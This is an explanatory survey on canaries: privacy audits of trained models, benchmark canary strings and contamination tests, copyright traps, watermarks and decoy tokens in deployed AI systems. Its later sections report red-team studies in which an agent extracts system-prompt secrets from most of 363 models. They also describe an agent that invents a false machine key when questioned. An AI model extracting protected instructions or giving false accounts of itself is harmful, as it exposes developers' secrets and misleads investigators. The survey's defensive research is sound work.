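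In the first trial of the method, Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven upper bound of ε = 4. They got a lower bound of 1.8 by using the weights from every step of training, and the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant that gives better estimates, in which the tester arranges the canaries in sets and guesses which one from each set was in the training data.

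### What a low bound proves

An audit can refute a claimed ε by finding a lower bound above it, but a lower bound below the claimed value doesn't confirm the claim, because the true ε may be anywhere above the bound. For example, a finding that ε is at least 0.1 is compatible with either excellent privacy or none. It shows only that one attack, with one set of canaries and one kind of access to the model, revealed little leakage.

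Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that one-run audits can miss a leak even with the best possible canaries and guesses. They give three simple procedures that have no differential privacy at all, so that ε is infinite, but for which the tester's guesses are hardly better than chance. Translated to a shop that holds customers' letters, the procedures would be roughly these:

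- The shop publishes one letter, chosen at random. That customer has lost all privacy, but the tester learns nothing about the others, so if she has to make many guesses about half of them will be wrong.
- The shop has a 1% chance of publishing every letter and otherwise publishes nothing. On average the tester can get 50.5% of her guesses right. In a single run, she will probably see nothing wrong.
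- The shop publishes only whether the number of canaries in its data is odd or even. Someone who knew about every canary but one could work out the last, but the tester doesn't know about any of them.

Keinan and colleagues call the third problem interference. They find that it is still a serious obstacle in audits of DP-SGD, which adds together the effects of many examples. An audit with many training runs doesn't have these limits. With the right pair of datasets and enough runs, its bound approaches the true ε for any procedure.

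### Why weak canaries understate leakage

An audit also gives a low estimate of privacy leakage if the canaries are hard to memorise. Panda and colleagues use this to explain why developers who plant random canaries in their models have reported little memorisation, even though other researchers have extracted real training data from such models. Those researchers found whatever was easiest to extract, and the canaries weren't necessarily the easiest texts to memorise.

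Panda and colleagues compared several kinds of canary on ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each canary consisted of an ordinary passage followed by a short secret, usually one token long. They fine-tuned the models on data such as PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which people describe themselves. The 1,000 canary secrets made up less than 0.003% of its 36 million tokens. The secret was one of the following:

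- a random token, the usual choice;
- one of the rarest tokens in the data;
- part of a pair of tokens that seldom occur together;
- a token that the model considered unlikely at that point;
- a new token, which the developer adds to the vocabulary and uses only in canaries.

The table gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% for four of the models, none of which used differential privacy.

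| Model | Random token | Rare token | Unlikely pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4% | 11% | 20% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4% | 15% | 19% | 50% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 41% | 49% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44% | 50% | 52% | 28% |

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the unrounded rates were 4.2% with random tokens and 49.6% with new ones. Before any allowance for sample size, the first rate implies that ε is at least 1.4 and the second that it is at least 3.9. This difference comes entirely from the choice of canary. New tokens work well because earlier training has not adjusted their weights, so even a little training leaves a clear trace. But new tokens did worse than random ones on Llama-3.2-1B, at least with the learning rate that gave the best model, so a tester should try more than one kind.

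In these tests the models learned to predict only the secret. When they learned to predict the whole passage, as in the first stage of training, recognition usually fell sharply. GPT-2 small's recognition rate for new tokens dropped to 1%, no better than chance.

Panda and colleagues then audited GPT-2 small after training it with DP-SGD and a proven upper limit of ε = 4. They inserted about half of 1,000 canaries and made 100 guesses about which ones they had inserted, using only the finished model's token probabilities. Averaged over four set-ups, the lower bound on ε was 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random ones, at 95% confidence. They describe this as the first audit of a language model to find a meaningful bound under such realistic conditions.

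The test setup still made the canaries much easier to detect. Panda and colleagues replaced the ordinary passages with random tokens, and the model processed each canary about 100 times. When it processed each one only about once, the audit detected no leakage.

### Canaries that resemble real emails

A canary can also be too strange for a model to learn. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Google, June 2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues look for canaries that are odd enough to identify but similar enough to real text for the model to learn. This matters for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, because a model trained this way may not be able to learn complete nonsense.

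To make canaries, testers prompt a version of the model to write emails and raise its temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 0.8 the emails look fairly normal, while at 3 they look almost like random tokens. Testers need to know only the general format of the private data, and they can read and repeat the canaries without putting anyone's privacy at risk.

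Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails. For each kind of canary, they made 6,000 examples, inserted half and kept the rest for comparison. In the main tests, each inserted canary appeared ten times, and together the canaries replaced 6.4% of the training emails. A company auditing a model it meant to release would probably use fewer canaries.

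They measured leakage with μ (mu) instead of ε. The scores of inserted and omitted canaries can be pictured as two bell curves of the same width, with μ as the distance between their centres in standard deviations. At μ = 0 the tester can't tell the two groups apart. Recognising 40% of the inserted canaries at a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to a μ of about 2.1.

High-temperature canaries gave the strongest membership inference, ahead of random tokens, real emails, invented personal details and repeated unlikely pairs. Random tokens were weak unless they appeared 30 times. In the extraction test, the attacker supplied the first 50 tokens of a canary and the model had to complete the next ten. Canaries generated at lower temperatures, between 0.8 and 1.5, worked best in this test because a model is less likely to produce a very odd sequence even if it has partly memorised it.

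In some tests with differentially private training, the high-temperature canaries leaked while every other kind had a μ below 1.35, which corresponds to recognising 75% of members at a false-positive rate of 25%. An auditor using only the older canaries could have concluded that these models leaked very little. Mitchell and colleagues consider low measured leakage necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD.

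### Auditing synthetic data

Some organisations keep the fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic data, which are new examples the model wrote. A simple audit is to search these examples for text that resembles a canary. But a canary might slightly change the word choice across thousands of examples without appearing in any of them.

To detect such changes, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails with the fine-tuned model and trained a second copy of the original Gemma model on them. They then tested whether the second model gave higher probabilities to the inserted canaries than to the omitted ones. This detected much more leakage than an earlier method that counts pairs of neighbouring tokens. The second model could even complete some canaries, although an attacker in this position would have seen only the synthetic emails.

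(The paper's pseudocode also passes the inserted canaries to the second model's training, which would spoil the audit. This is probably a slip, because the text describes training on the synthetic emails alone.)

Synthetic data leaked considerably less than the fine-tuned model itself, so keeping the model private helps. How much it helps may depend on the amount of synthetic data, which Mitchell and colleagues didn't vary.

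### How the secret's context changes an audit

Canaries for an audit must also match the way real secrets appear in the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three other image-reading models to find buttons and text fields in screenshots, and added canaries that asked for a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. During training, the code was either visible in the screenshot or blacked out, and they always hid it when they measured exposure. The models hardly memorised codes that they could copy from the screenshot, and text-only models in their other tests also hardly memorised codes that they could copy.

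Median exposure in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached the maximum of 14.3 bits after four appearances when the codes were blacked out, but was only 1.4 bits after 128 appearances when they were visible. At the maximum, the right code ranked first among 20,000 candidates. There were nearly nine trillion possible codes, so this result doesn't show that an attacker could have found the right one by search.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed the model altered codes that it had to convert. After four appearances, reversing the characters left median exposure below 2 bits, and shifting each character four places through the alphabet or digits gave 3.1 bits. Doing both to all eight characters after the prefix gave 8.8 bits. Every screenshot contained enough information to work out the answer, but the model generally memorised more as the conversion became more complicated.

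As in the text-only tests, more frequent canaries raised the exposure of rarer ones, here from a median of 4.1 bits to 7.0 for codes that appeared once. The canaries in a 1,000-canary audit may therefore increase the leakage they are meant to measure. The audit can still refute a claimed ε, since differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including one full of canaries. But the same leakage might not occur in a model trained without canaries.

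Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore recommend repeating an audit with different timing and different accompanying canaries.

### Whether canaries should be unusual or typical

Panda and colleagues want to use the canaries that a model memorises most easily, and argue that testing only real training data may underestimate the leakage. Mitchell and colleagues object that canaries made from new tokens or unseen pairs couldn't occur in a real user's data. They add that more natural canaries may do more to reassure users about data like their own. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that results from artificial codes don't directly show the risk to real private records, and leave open which canaries would best represent those records.

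Much of this disagreement disappears once the tester specifies what she wants to know. If she wants to know whether a training procedure ever leaks more than its claimed ε, she should use the canaries that are easiest to detect. These can contain new tokens that no customer would write, because the guarantee covers every possible record and a single exception refutes it. If she wants to know how much a typical customer's letter leaks, she needs canaries with the format, length and number of repetitions of real letters. When the developer hasn't claimed any ε, the second question is usually more useful, and new-token canaries are little help in answering it.

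A reassuring result for typical records doesn't show that unusual ones are safe. If the shop has 4,999 ordinary letters about late parcels and one in Welsh about a rare disease, the model is more likely to memorise the Welsh one. An average over typical canaries would miss this, so the shop could write some canaries in rare languages or about rare subjects and report their results separately.

All of these methods require someone to plant canaries before training. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) proposes a way to audit a model that already exists. Training data from the internet often contains random strings in a fixed format, such as shortened web links and the keys that programmers use to log in to other computers. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and use them as non-members, which makes the comparison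 fair. Because the strings are random characters, the results are a better guide to how much a model leaks keys than to how much it leaks prose such as letters.

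## Marker strings that show a text was used in training

Benchmark authors put a canary string, a unique marker, into every file they publish because they can't plant canaries in a company's training data. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to designing benchmarks, gives two uses for the string. Developers can search their data for it and remove the documents that contain it, so their models don't learn the test questions. If a model later prints the string, the benchmark's authors know its developer missed at least one of those documents.

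### The BIG-bench string

The best-known canary string is a long hexadecimal number from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. In *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Alice Blair explains that many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings, so that a developer who filters only for BIG-bench also removes those benchmarks. Bloggers also add the string to posts about AI evaluations.

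Several models can print the marker string anyway. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can, as can GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 that wasn't trained to be a chatbot. In November 2025, Blair reported in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro prints it reliably, and her later post adds Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

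### What printing the string shows

If a model prints such a long number correctly without searching the web, the string was in its training data. But the document with the string may not have contained any test questions.

Blair infers from the string that Google probably trained Gemini on a wide range of benchmark data. Dave Orr of Google replied that the company doesn't filter for canary strings but removes documents that contain benchmark questions, whether or not they include the string. A blog post that quotes only the string would stay in the data, so Gemini could have learned the string from such posts even if Google had removed every question. The string is therefore weak evidence that Gemini was trained on the questions.

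Orr considers Google's filter stronger than a search for marker strings, though he would use both. Zvi Mowshowitz also recommends both in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, because a document with the string may discuss a test without copying it. Using both seems right, since searching for the string takes little compute and also finds benchmarks that Google hasn't thought to look for.

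Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain because Anthropic says in the model's system card, a report on its testing, that it removed documents containing the BIG-bench string or the Alignment Research Center's similar string. Perhaps some document contained the string without its hyphens or with a line break in the middle, which an exact search would miss. Blair doesn't think Anthropic's public statements are enough to settle the question.

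Testers get better evidence by asking the model to reproduce the test material. According to jmason.ie, GPT-4-base perfectly recalled large portions of the code for 4 of 19 tasks, including one on simple arithmetic. Results from four tasks and one model don't support the site's broader conclusion that models do well on benchmarks because they trained on the tests.

Even proof that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions doesn't show how much that training raised its score. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that researchers deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. Its scores rose less than they had expected, and they think the ordinary text in the training mix limited the gain.

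### Why a missing string proves little

A model may have trained on the benchmark and still fail to print the string, because the string appeared too few times in the training data or the model needs a different prompt. The developer may also have deleted the string and kept the questions. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers know about them and cooperate, so they don't stop a developer who wants a higher score.

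Copies of a benchmark often lack the marker string, because people who post a question on a forum seldom copy the marker at the top of the file. Besides searching for marker strings, Anthropic removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, and documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a benchmark.

Questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still got into the training data. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to find a probability as a fraction and add its numerator and denominator. Its working ended with 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorisation. It found that the training data contained rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by models, and it now asks people who publish models' answers to attach canary strings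 to them.

Benchmark authors can also encrypt the test files and publish the key. A crawler (a program that collects web pages) will then save only unreadable text, though a person can still read the files with the key. *BetterBench* repeats a warning that ordinary compression isn't enough, since some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically.

Some newer benchmarks specify how to recognise the string in a model's output. *AgentFairBench* (2026) checks for an exact match and then for near matches, in case a model changes a character. The string has 28 characters, but 22 of them are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that reproduced this pattern but got the other six characters wrong would still match 79% of the string, so a near match can show memorisation only if the threshold is well above 79%.

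*AgentFairBench* puts the same string in its public files and its unpublished questions. If a model prints the string and its developer never had access to the public files, *AgentFairBench* would conclude that the private questions had leaked. But a developer can hardly prove that it never collected those files. Using a different string for each set would solve this problem.

Other testers rely mainly on problems that are newer than the models' training data. *Harness or Model?* (2026) uses programming problems from after March 2, 2026, which is 30 days after the latest training cutoff of any model in the study. It also embeds canary strings in its private tasks but doesn't check whether the models can print them. Comparing dates requires the developers' stated cutoffs, because a model's own answer is unreliable. A DeepSeek model gave three different cutoff dates when asked repeatedly.

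### Ranking the published version against withheld ones

A benchmark author can detect much weaker memorisation if she publishes one of many equally likely versions of a text. Suppose she writes a passage with ten places where either of two words would do, such as "big" or "large". This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. She picks one at random, publishes it and keeps the others secret. When a new model is available, she calculates the probability it assigns to each version and ranks the versions by probability.

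As with a canary sequence, the published version is chosen at random, so it is equally likely to have any rank under a model that has never seen the passage. It therefore ranks first by chance about once in a thousand times, which corresponds to an exposure of 10 bits.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove the general rule that if the author picks one of *N* versions at random and accuses the developer whenever that version ranks among the top *k*, the chance of a false accusation is at most *k*/*N*. They suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article.

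Their paper mainly argues against using ordinary membership inference as evidence in court. To show that a model's behaviour is unusual, a copyright owner has to know how the model would have behaved without the text, and nobody can retrain a commercial model to find out. Newer articles aren't a fair comparison because a test can tell them apart by date. Even unpublished drafts of the same article are a poor comparison because other websites may have quoted or discussed the published version. A model could then assign a higher probability to that version without having trained on the article itself.

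With a random marker, the owner of a text doesn't have to guess how the model normally behaves. The marker doesn't show where the developer got the text, though, because copies may contain it too. The owner also needs the model's token probabilities and has to allow for the number of models she checks, just as a tester allows for the number of canaries.

### Using the order of the test questions

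*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to benchmarks that contain no marker. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that has memorised part of the file may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. There is no reason to expect this difference in a model that hasn't seen the benchmark.

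The simplest test shuffles the whole benchmark many times and checks how often the model assigns a higher probability to a shuffled order than to the published one. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this strong by chance) is about 1%. A tester would need about 100 billion shuffles to reach a *p*-value of one in 100 billion.

Oren and colleagues avoid this by dividing the benchmark into 50 blocks. Within each block, they compare the probability of the published order with the average for about 50 shuffled orders. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the published order is consistently more probable across the blocks, even if the difference in each block is small.

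To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added ten test sets to the training data, most with about 1,000 questions, between 1 and 100 times each. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more, with *p*-values below one in 10 billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it detected some sets that appeared twice and became fairly reliable at about four copies.

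They then examined four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with *p* = 0.001. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark in the main comparison, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, so this result is only suggestive. The other results don't rule out contamination, but they make it unlikely that the models saw most of these benchmarks more than two to ten times in their published order.

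*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, used the same test on models with about 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all of them except the base version of Google's Gemma. A possible objection is that some of these benchmarks have a natural order. XQuAD, for example, has several questions about each passage, and if those are next to each other in the file, a model may assign a higher probability to the published order without having been trained on it. The negative result for the Gemma base model is some evidence against this explanation, since a natural order should have affected that model too.

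Oren and colleagues ask benchmark authors to shuffle their questions before release and to state that they did. This would remove doubt about whether the published order is random, but a developer could still defeat the test by reshuffling the questions before training.

### Watermarking the questions

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a later method that puts the evidence in the wording of each question. Before release, a language model rephrases the questions and adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Each time the model chooses a token, a secret key determines which of the possible tokens are green, and the software makes the model favour them. In one example, a rephrased question about acceleration reads normally even though 73% of its tokens are green.

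To test another model, the benchmark's creators have it predict the tokens of the questions and count how many predictions are green. If half of all tokens are green, a model uninfluenced by the watermark has less than a one in 10,000 chance of picking at least 560 green tokens in 1,000 independent predictions. Unlike the order test, this can work even if a developer shuffles the questions. But the creators have to watermark the benchmark before they publish it, so the test can't help with older benchmarks.

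### Traps in books and articles

Authors and publishers also want to know whether developers trained on their work. Mapmakers used to add invented streets so they could recognise copies of their maps. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tests the same idea with invented passages in books.

Researchers worked with the team that trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 3 trillion tokens. Two existing methods could barely tell which unmarked books were in the training data. The researchers inserted a unique marker string, or trap, of 25, 50 or 100 tokens into each of several thousand other books, repeating it between 1 and 1,000 times.

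The table gives the results for the best detection method. Each figure is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen inserted trap above one that was left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

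Only long traps repeated many times left a clear trace. The average book had about 98,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would roughly double its length. Unusual wording made these long, frequent traps easier to detect, and the score rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to 0.8 for the least.

Meeus and colleagues describe a score of 0.75 as reliable detection, but it isn't reliable enough for a dispute about one book. If the scores of inserted and omitted traps form two bell curves of equal width, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect only about 8% of the inserted traps. Under the same assumption, a test that combined 25 independent traps would detect their use about 99% of the time. A novelist can't insert that many traps without ruining the novel, but a news publisher could hide each one in a thousand articles. The researchers put a trap in an invisible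 part of a web page and confirmed that a crawler of the kind used by Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, collected it.

Marker strings were hard to detect in CroissantLLM because the model was small and trained on so much text. Detection took far fewer copies of a string in the larger Hubble model, which was trained on a sixth as many tokens.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, combine repeated markers with the ranking method. The owner adds a randomly chosen sequence of characters to many documents and later compares the model's response to that sequence with its response to others she could have chosen. In tests on small models, the evidence grew with the number of marked documents up to about 200 and then hardly changed. Longer sequences raised this limit.

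Researchers tested whether marker strings could work on a large model by looking for random-looking codes already in the training data of BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect codes that occurred at least 90 times. Markers became harder to detect as the training data grew, but they remained strongly detectable if the model grew too.

The same researchers tried a marker that readers can't see, made by replacing some letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. For a collection of 256 documents, this worked about as well as a random sequence of 20 characters when the substitutions varied from word to word. But it became weaker when several owners marked their documents this way, whereas random sequences didn't interfere with each other.

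### Training on another model's output

Companies that sell access to a model may forbid customers to train other models on its output. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, use watermarks to detect such training. If a company's model favours green tokens, a second model that trains on its output picks up a slight preference for the same tokens. The company can test for that preference with its secret key.

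Fernandez's thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on instructions and answers that another model had written. They could detect the watermark with a *p*-value below one in 100,000 when only 5% of the training text carried it. Without a watermark, it was difficult to detect that a model had been trained on the text in the most realistic settings. The 5% figure applies to fine-tuning. The first stage of training uses far more text, so 5% of it would be an enormous amount.

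A positive result shows that watermarked text was in the training data. It doesn't show who collected it, because customers publish a lot of chatbot output and a developer may have gathered it from the web without knowing. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a model can learn to write watermarked text itself, so a hostile developer could forge another company's watermark. In the same study, fine-tuning on ordinary text removed this ability. A developer might hide the evidence this way, although a sensitive test could still find a trace.

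### Removing duplicates, filtering and paraphrasing

Developers can unintentionally destroy a marker when they clean their training data for ordinary reasons. The table gives the likely effect of cleaning on each method.

| Evidence | Removing duplicates | Filtering | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | The string survives in documents that otherwise differ | A search for the string removes marked documents, as the authors intended | Usually deletes the string |
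| Order of questions | May leave one copy, which is too few to detect | A search for the questions removes the benchmark | Weakens the evidence, because the test uses the original wording |
| Repeated trap or random sequence | Removing repeated passages deletes most copies | Common quality filters may miss it | Usually deletes it |
| Watermarked wording | Little effect within one text, because no passage has to repeat | There is no visible marker to search for | Weakens the pattern by replacing words |

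Most developers remove only duplicate documents, according to Meeus and colleagues, so a trap repeated many times within one book would stay in the training data. Removing repeated passages would delete it, but this takes a lot of computation on terabytes of text. Meeus and colleagues also found that two common types of quality filter, including one that removes unusually unpredictable text, didn't affect their traps.

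An owner can make duplicate traps harder to find by changing a few words in each copy. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (Shilov and Meeus, 2024) found that models still memorise traps with such changes. Memorisation stayed about the same even when the changes were spread out to leave as little exact overlap as possible, which made the copies very unlikely to count as duplicates. This fits the later experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a model learned a text from damaged versions of it. Letters from other alphabets are easier to remove, since a developer can convert them all back with a simple program.

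Paraphrasing is the most serious problem for benchmark authors, because a model can still learn the answer from a reworded question. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that searches for matching words also miss cases where a model can retrieve the answer from one source. It recommends questions whose answers no single source states, so that the model has to combine several. A model is less likely to have trained on new questions, but an agent with web access can find the answers on the day they appear. Testers have to check the agent's searches and tool calls for this, because its training data will contain no trace of it.

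## Decoy strings that reveal leaks and misuse in deployed systems

A company that runs an AI system controls its databases and logs, so it can plant markers in the live product as well as in training data. A canary token is a decoy string, record or credential that no legitimate task needs. For example, a shop could add an invented customer with a random 16-character code to the database its chatbot searches. No real customer will ask about that account, so if the code appears in a chat, it points to a leak or misuse.

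The shop should tie the alarm to something no legitimate task causes, such as the decoy code appearing in a reply to a customer. If the alarm went off whenever a program read the code, it would go off every night, because a nightly backup copies every record in the database.

A "canary release" of software is a gradual rollout in which a few users get a new version first, so that faults appear before everyone has it. It is unrelated to canary tokens, because those users do real work with the new version, while nobody needs a canary token for their work.

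### From honeypots to canary tokens

Security specialists often call these decoys honeytokens, after honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract intruders. Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the word on a mailing list in February 2003, when he suggested using accounts and documents as decoys. Lance Spitzner replied that the idea was new to him (*Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, 2003). By April, Spitzner was suggesting fake numbers inside databases, because some companies had taken weeks to notice a theft (*Honeytokens and detection*, 2003).

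A 2003 article for Symantec gives the example of a hospital that adds a fake medical record for "John F. Kennedy" to its database. Hundreds of employees may have good reasons to use the database, so it is hard to write rules for who may open which record. But no doctor is treating this patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably prying.

Later decoys work on the same principle. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists honeywords, which are decoy passwords stored among the real ones, and Canarytokens, an online service that generates decoy links and documents. If a website stores 19 honeywords with each real password, a thief who steals the list and tries one of an account's 20 passwords at random has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

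### Where tokens go and what each alarm shows

| Where the token is | What can detect it | What an alarm shows |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A filter on the model's replies | The model repeated part of its system prompt |
| Document store | A filter on replies, or a log of network traffic | A document that nobody needed left the store |
| Another user's record | A filter on replies to everyone else | One user's data reached another user |
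| Decoy credential | A log of login attempts | A person or program found the credential and tried it |
| Decoy tool in an agent's settings | The server behind the tool | A person or program connected to the tool or used it |

Each detection method has gaps. A rule that searches network traffic for the string can't find it if the traffic is encrypted, so the Symantec article suggests also monitoring which files people open.

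The right alarm for a decoy tool depends on what a company's own agents normally do. Thinkst sells canary tokens, and its *one for all the models out there* (2026) describes a fake entry for a settings file that lists an agent's tools. Customers who don't use such tools can set the alarm to go off at any connection to the decoy, but those who do should set it to go off only when the decoy is used, presumably because a normal agent may connect to every listed tool when it starts.

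Agents also need real credentials, and a model can leak any credential it can read. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype in which the software that runs the tools keeps the real credentials and the model sees only decoys. If a decoy appears in the model's output, the alarm goes off and the real credential is still safe. The prototype doesn't cover credentials that the model passes to a tool, although agents often use them that way.

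### One planted email and two accounts

Testers can use a canary token to check whether the email assistant keeps each user's mail separate. Suppose they control two accounts, Ana's and Ben's. They send Ana an email from an invented supplier, Larkfield Pumps, containing a random 16-character order code. Then they log in as Ben and ask the assistant for the Larkfield order code.

If the code appears in Ben's reply, the testers know that:

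- text from Ana's mailbox reached Ben, because the assistant could not have guessed the code;
- the separation between the accounts failed at least once.

The testers don't yet know which part failed. The assistant may have searched both mailboxes or saved a note from Ana's mailbox in shared memory. If the developer trains the model on users' mail, the model may have memorised the code, but the testers can rule out memorisation by sending the email after training has finished. The alarm also doesn't show whether anyone has used the flaw before.

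If the code doesn't appear, the testers know only that these questions didn't reveal it in the replies they checked. They should also ask the same questions from Ana's account. If the assistant can't find the code there either, the code's absence from Ben's replies is no evidence that the accounts are separate.

More attempts make the negative result stronger. If 300 questions from Ben's account all fail to produce the code, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such questions would produce it. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of question.

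A filter on an assistant's replies also misses leaks that happen elsewhere. MITRE describes an attack from September 2025 on people who sent email through AI agents. The attacker published a working tool under the name of Postmark, an email service, waited until it had over 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. A filter on the agents' replies would have found nothing unusual. Testers could have caught the leak by checking the outgoing mail, or by sending a decoy login through the tool and watching for attempts to use it.

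### Leakage, misuse and intent

A decoy string has leaked when it reaches someone who should not have it, and it has been misused when a person or an agent acts on it. The Symantec article suggests planting an email in which a help desk appears to give the chief financial officer a new login for the company's accounts. The login has leaked if it appears in a summary for someone other than the officer, and it has been misused if somebody tries to log in with it.

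A company can plant an email with a different decoy login in each executive's mailbox, so that an attempt to use one identifies the mailbox it came from. The attempt doesn't show how the person got the login, and it may not even indicate a leak, because the executives might have noticed the strange email and tried the login themselves. The company should therefore tell the mailbox's owner about the decoy or plant it in an account that nobody reads.

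An alarm doesn't prove that whoever triggered it meant harm. Spitzner warns that an employee who opens a decoy file may simply be confused, and an AI agent can make a similar mistake. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, put a legitimate agent on a test network with several hostile ones. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened a page for programmers, found a decoy key there and used that instead. The defence treated it as an attacker and cut it off. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in this test.

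Details that an agent gives about itself may also be false. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a decoy service that asks visiting agents questions, including one about the key that identifies their computer. One agent made up a key. The alarm was still good evidence that an agent had visited, but the false key could have led investigators to the wrong machine.

### How many models reveal a secret in the system prompt

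A developer may put a password in the system prompt and tell the model to keep it secret. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested whether models keep such secrets, using 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They gave each model a random 16-character code and told it never to reveal the code in any form. An AI agent, directed by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code. The software hid the code from the agent, so the agent could learn only whether an attempt had succeeded.

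The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 17 models couldn't be tested, for example because they produced only sound. Excluding those, the agent obtained the code from 86% of the models. The remaining 50 never revealed it.

These figures count models that failed at least once, so they don't measure how often a model fails. Serpa and colleagues also stopped testing each model after its first failure and concentrated on the rest. The 50 models that never failed therefore withstood more attempts than most of the others, but a different method might still make them fail.

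The code had no meaning, and Serpa and colleagues leave open whether a model might more carefully protect something labelled as a patient's record. Their paper prints the code, so anyone who repeats the test should choose a new one in case later models have trained on the paper.

Developers are advised to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules with ordinary software outside the model. A canary token can safely go in the system prompt because it doesn't unlock anything. It shows when the instructions around it have leaked. An attacker can use leaked instructions to plan further attacks, as Microsoft's testers found with agents that disclosed their capabilities.

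### Detecting a leaked system prompt

Searching replies for a canary token placed in the system prompt can miss most leaks if the model repeats its instructions without the token. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested two open-source programs, Vigil and Rebuff, that put a random canary word before the system prompt and search each reply for it. They wrote 11,000 prompts in 11 classes that made an application built on GPT-3.5 reveal its instructions. With default settings, Vigil detected none of the leaks and Rebuff detected at most 1% in any class.

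They then changed Rebuff's system prompt to tell the model that the word was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for its instructions. Detection rose sharply to an average of 72%, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the class, but it still missed more than a quarter of the attacks. The result also depends on the model following the added instruction, so it may not carry over from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

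Another approach is to look for suspicious questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks each question by itself and then looks for groups of similar questions in the same session. A user who asks about the assistant's guidelines may just be curious, but asking for their exact wording in five different ways is probably an attempt to copy them. In tests with mixed traffic, the detector caught 91% to 100% of attack questions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of innocent ones.

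Even a 3.4% false-positive rate could produce mostly false alarms. If one question in 1,000 is an attack, then among 100,000 questions a detector would flag at most 100 attacks and about 3,400 harmless questions, so roughly 97% of its alarms would be false.

The detector also never reads the model's replies, so it detects attempts rather than leaks. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that a harmless question such as "How can you help me?" can reveal the content of a system prompt, because the prompt usually describes the model's role. The question contains nothing for a question detector to flag, and a canary token won't expose the leak if the model describes its role in its own words. A developer who wants to detect both attempts and leaks has to check the questions and the replies.

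### False alarms and missed leaks

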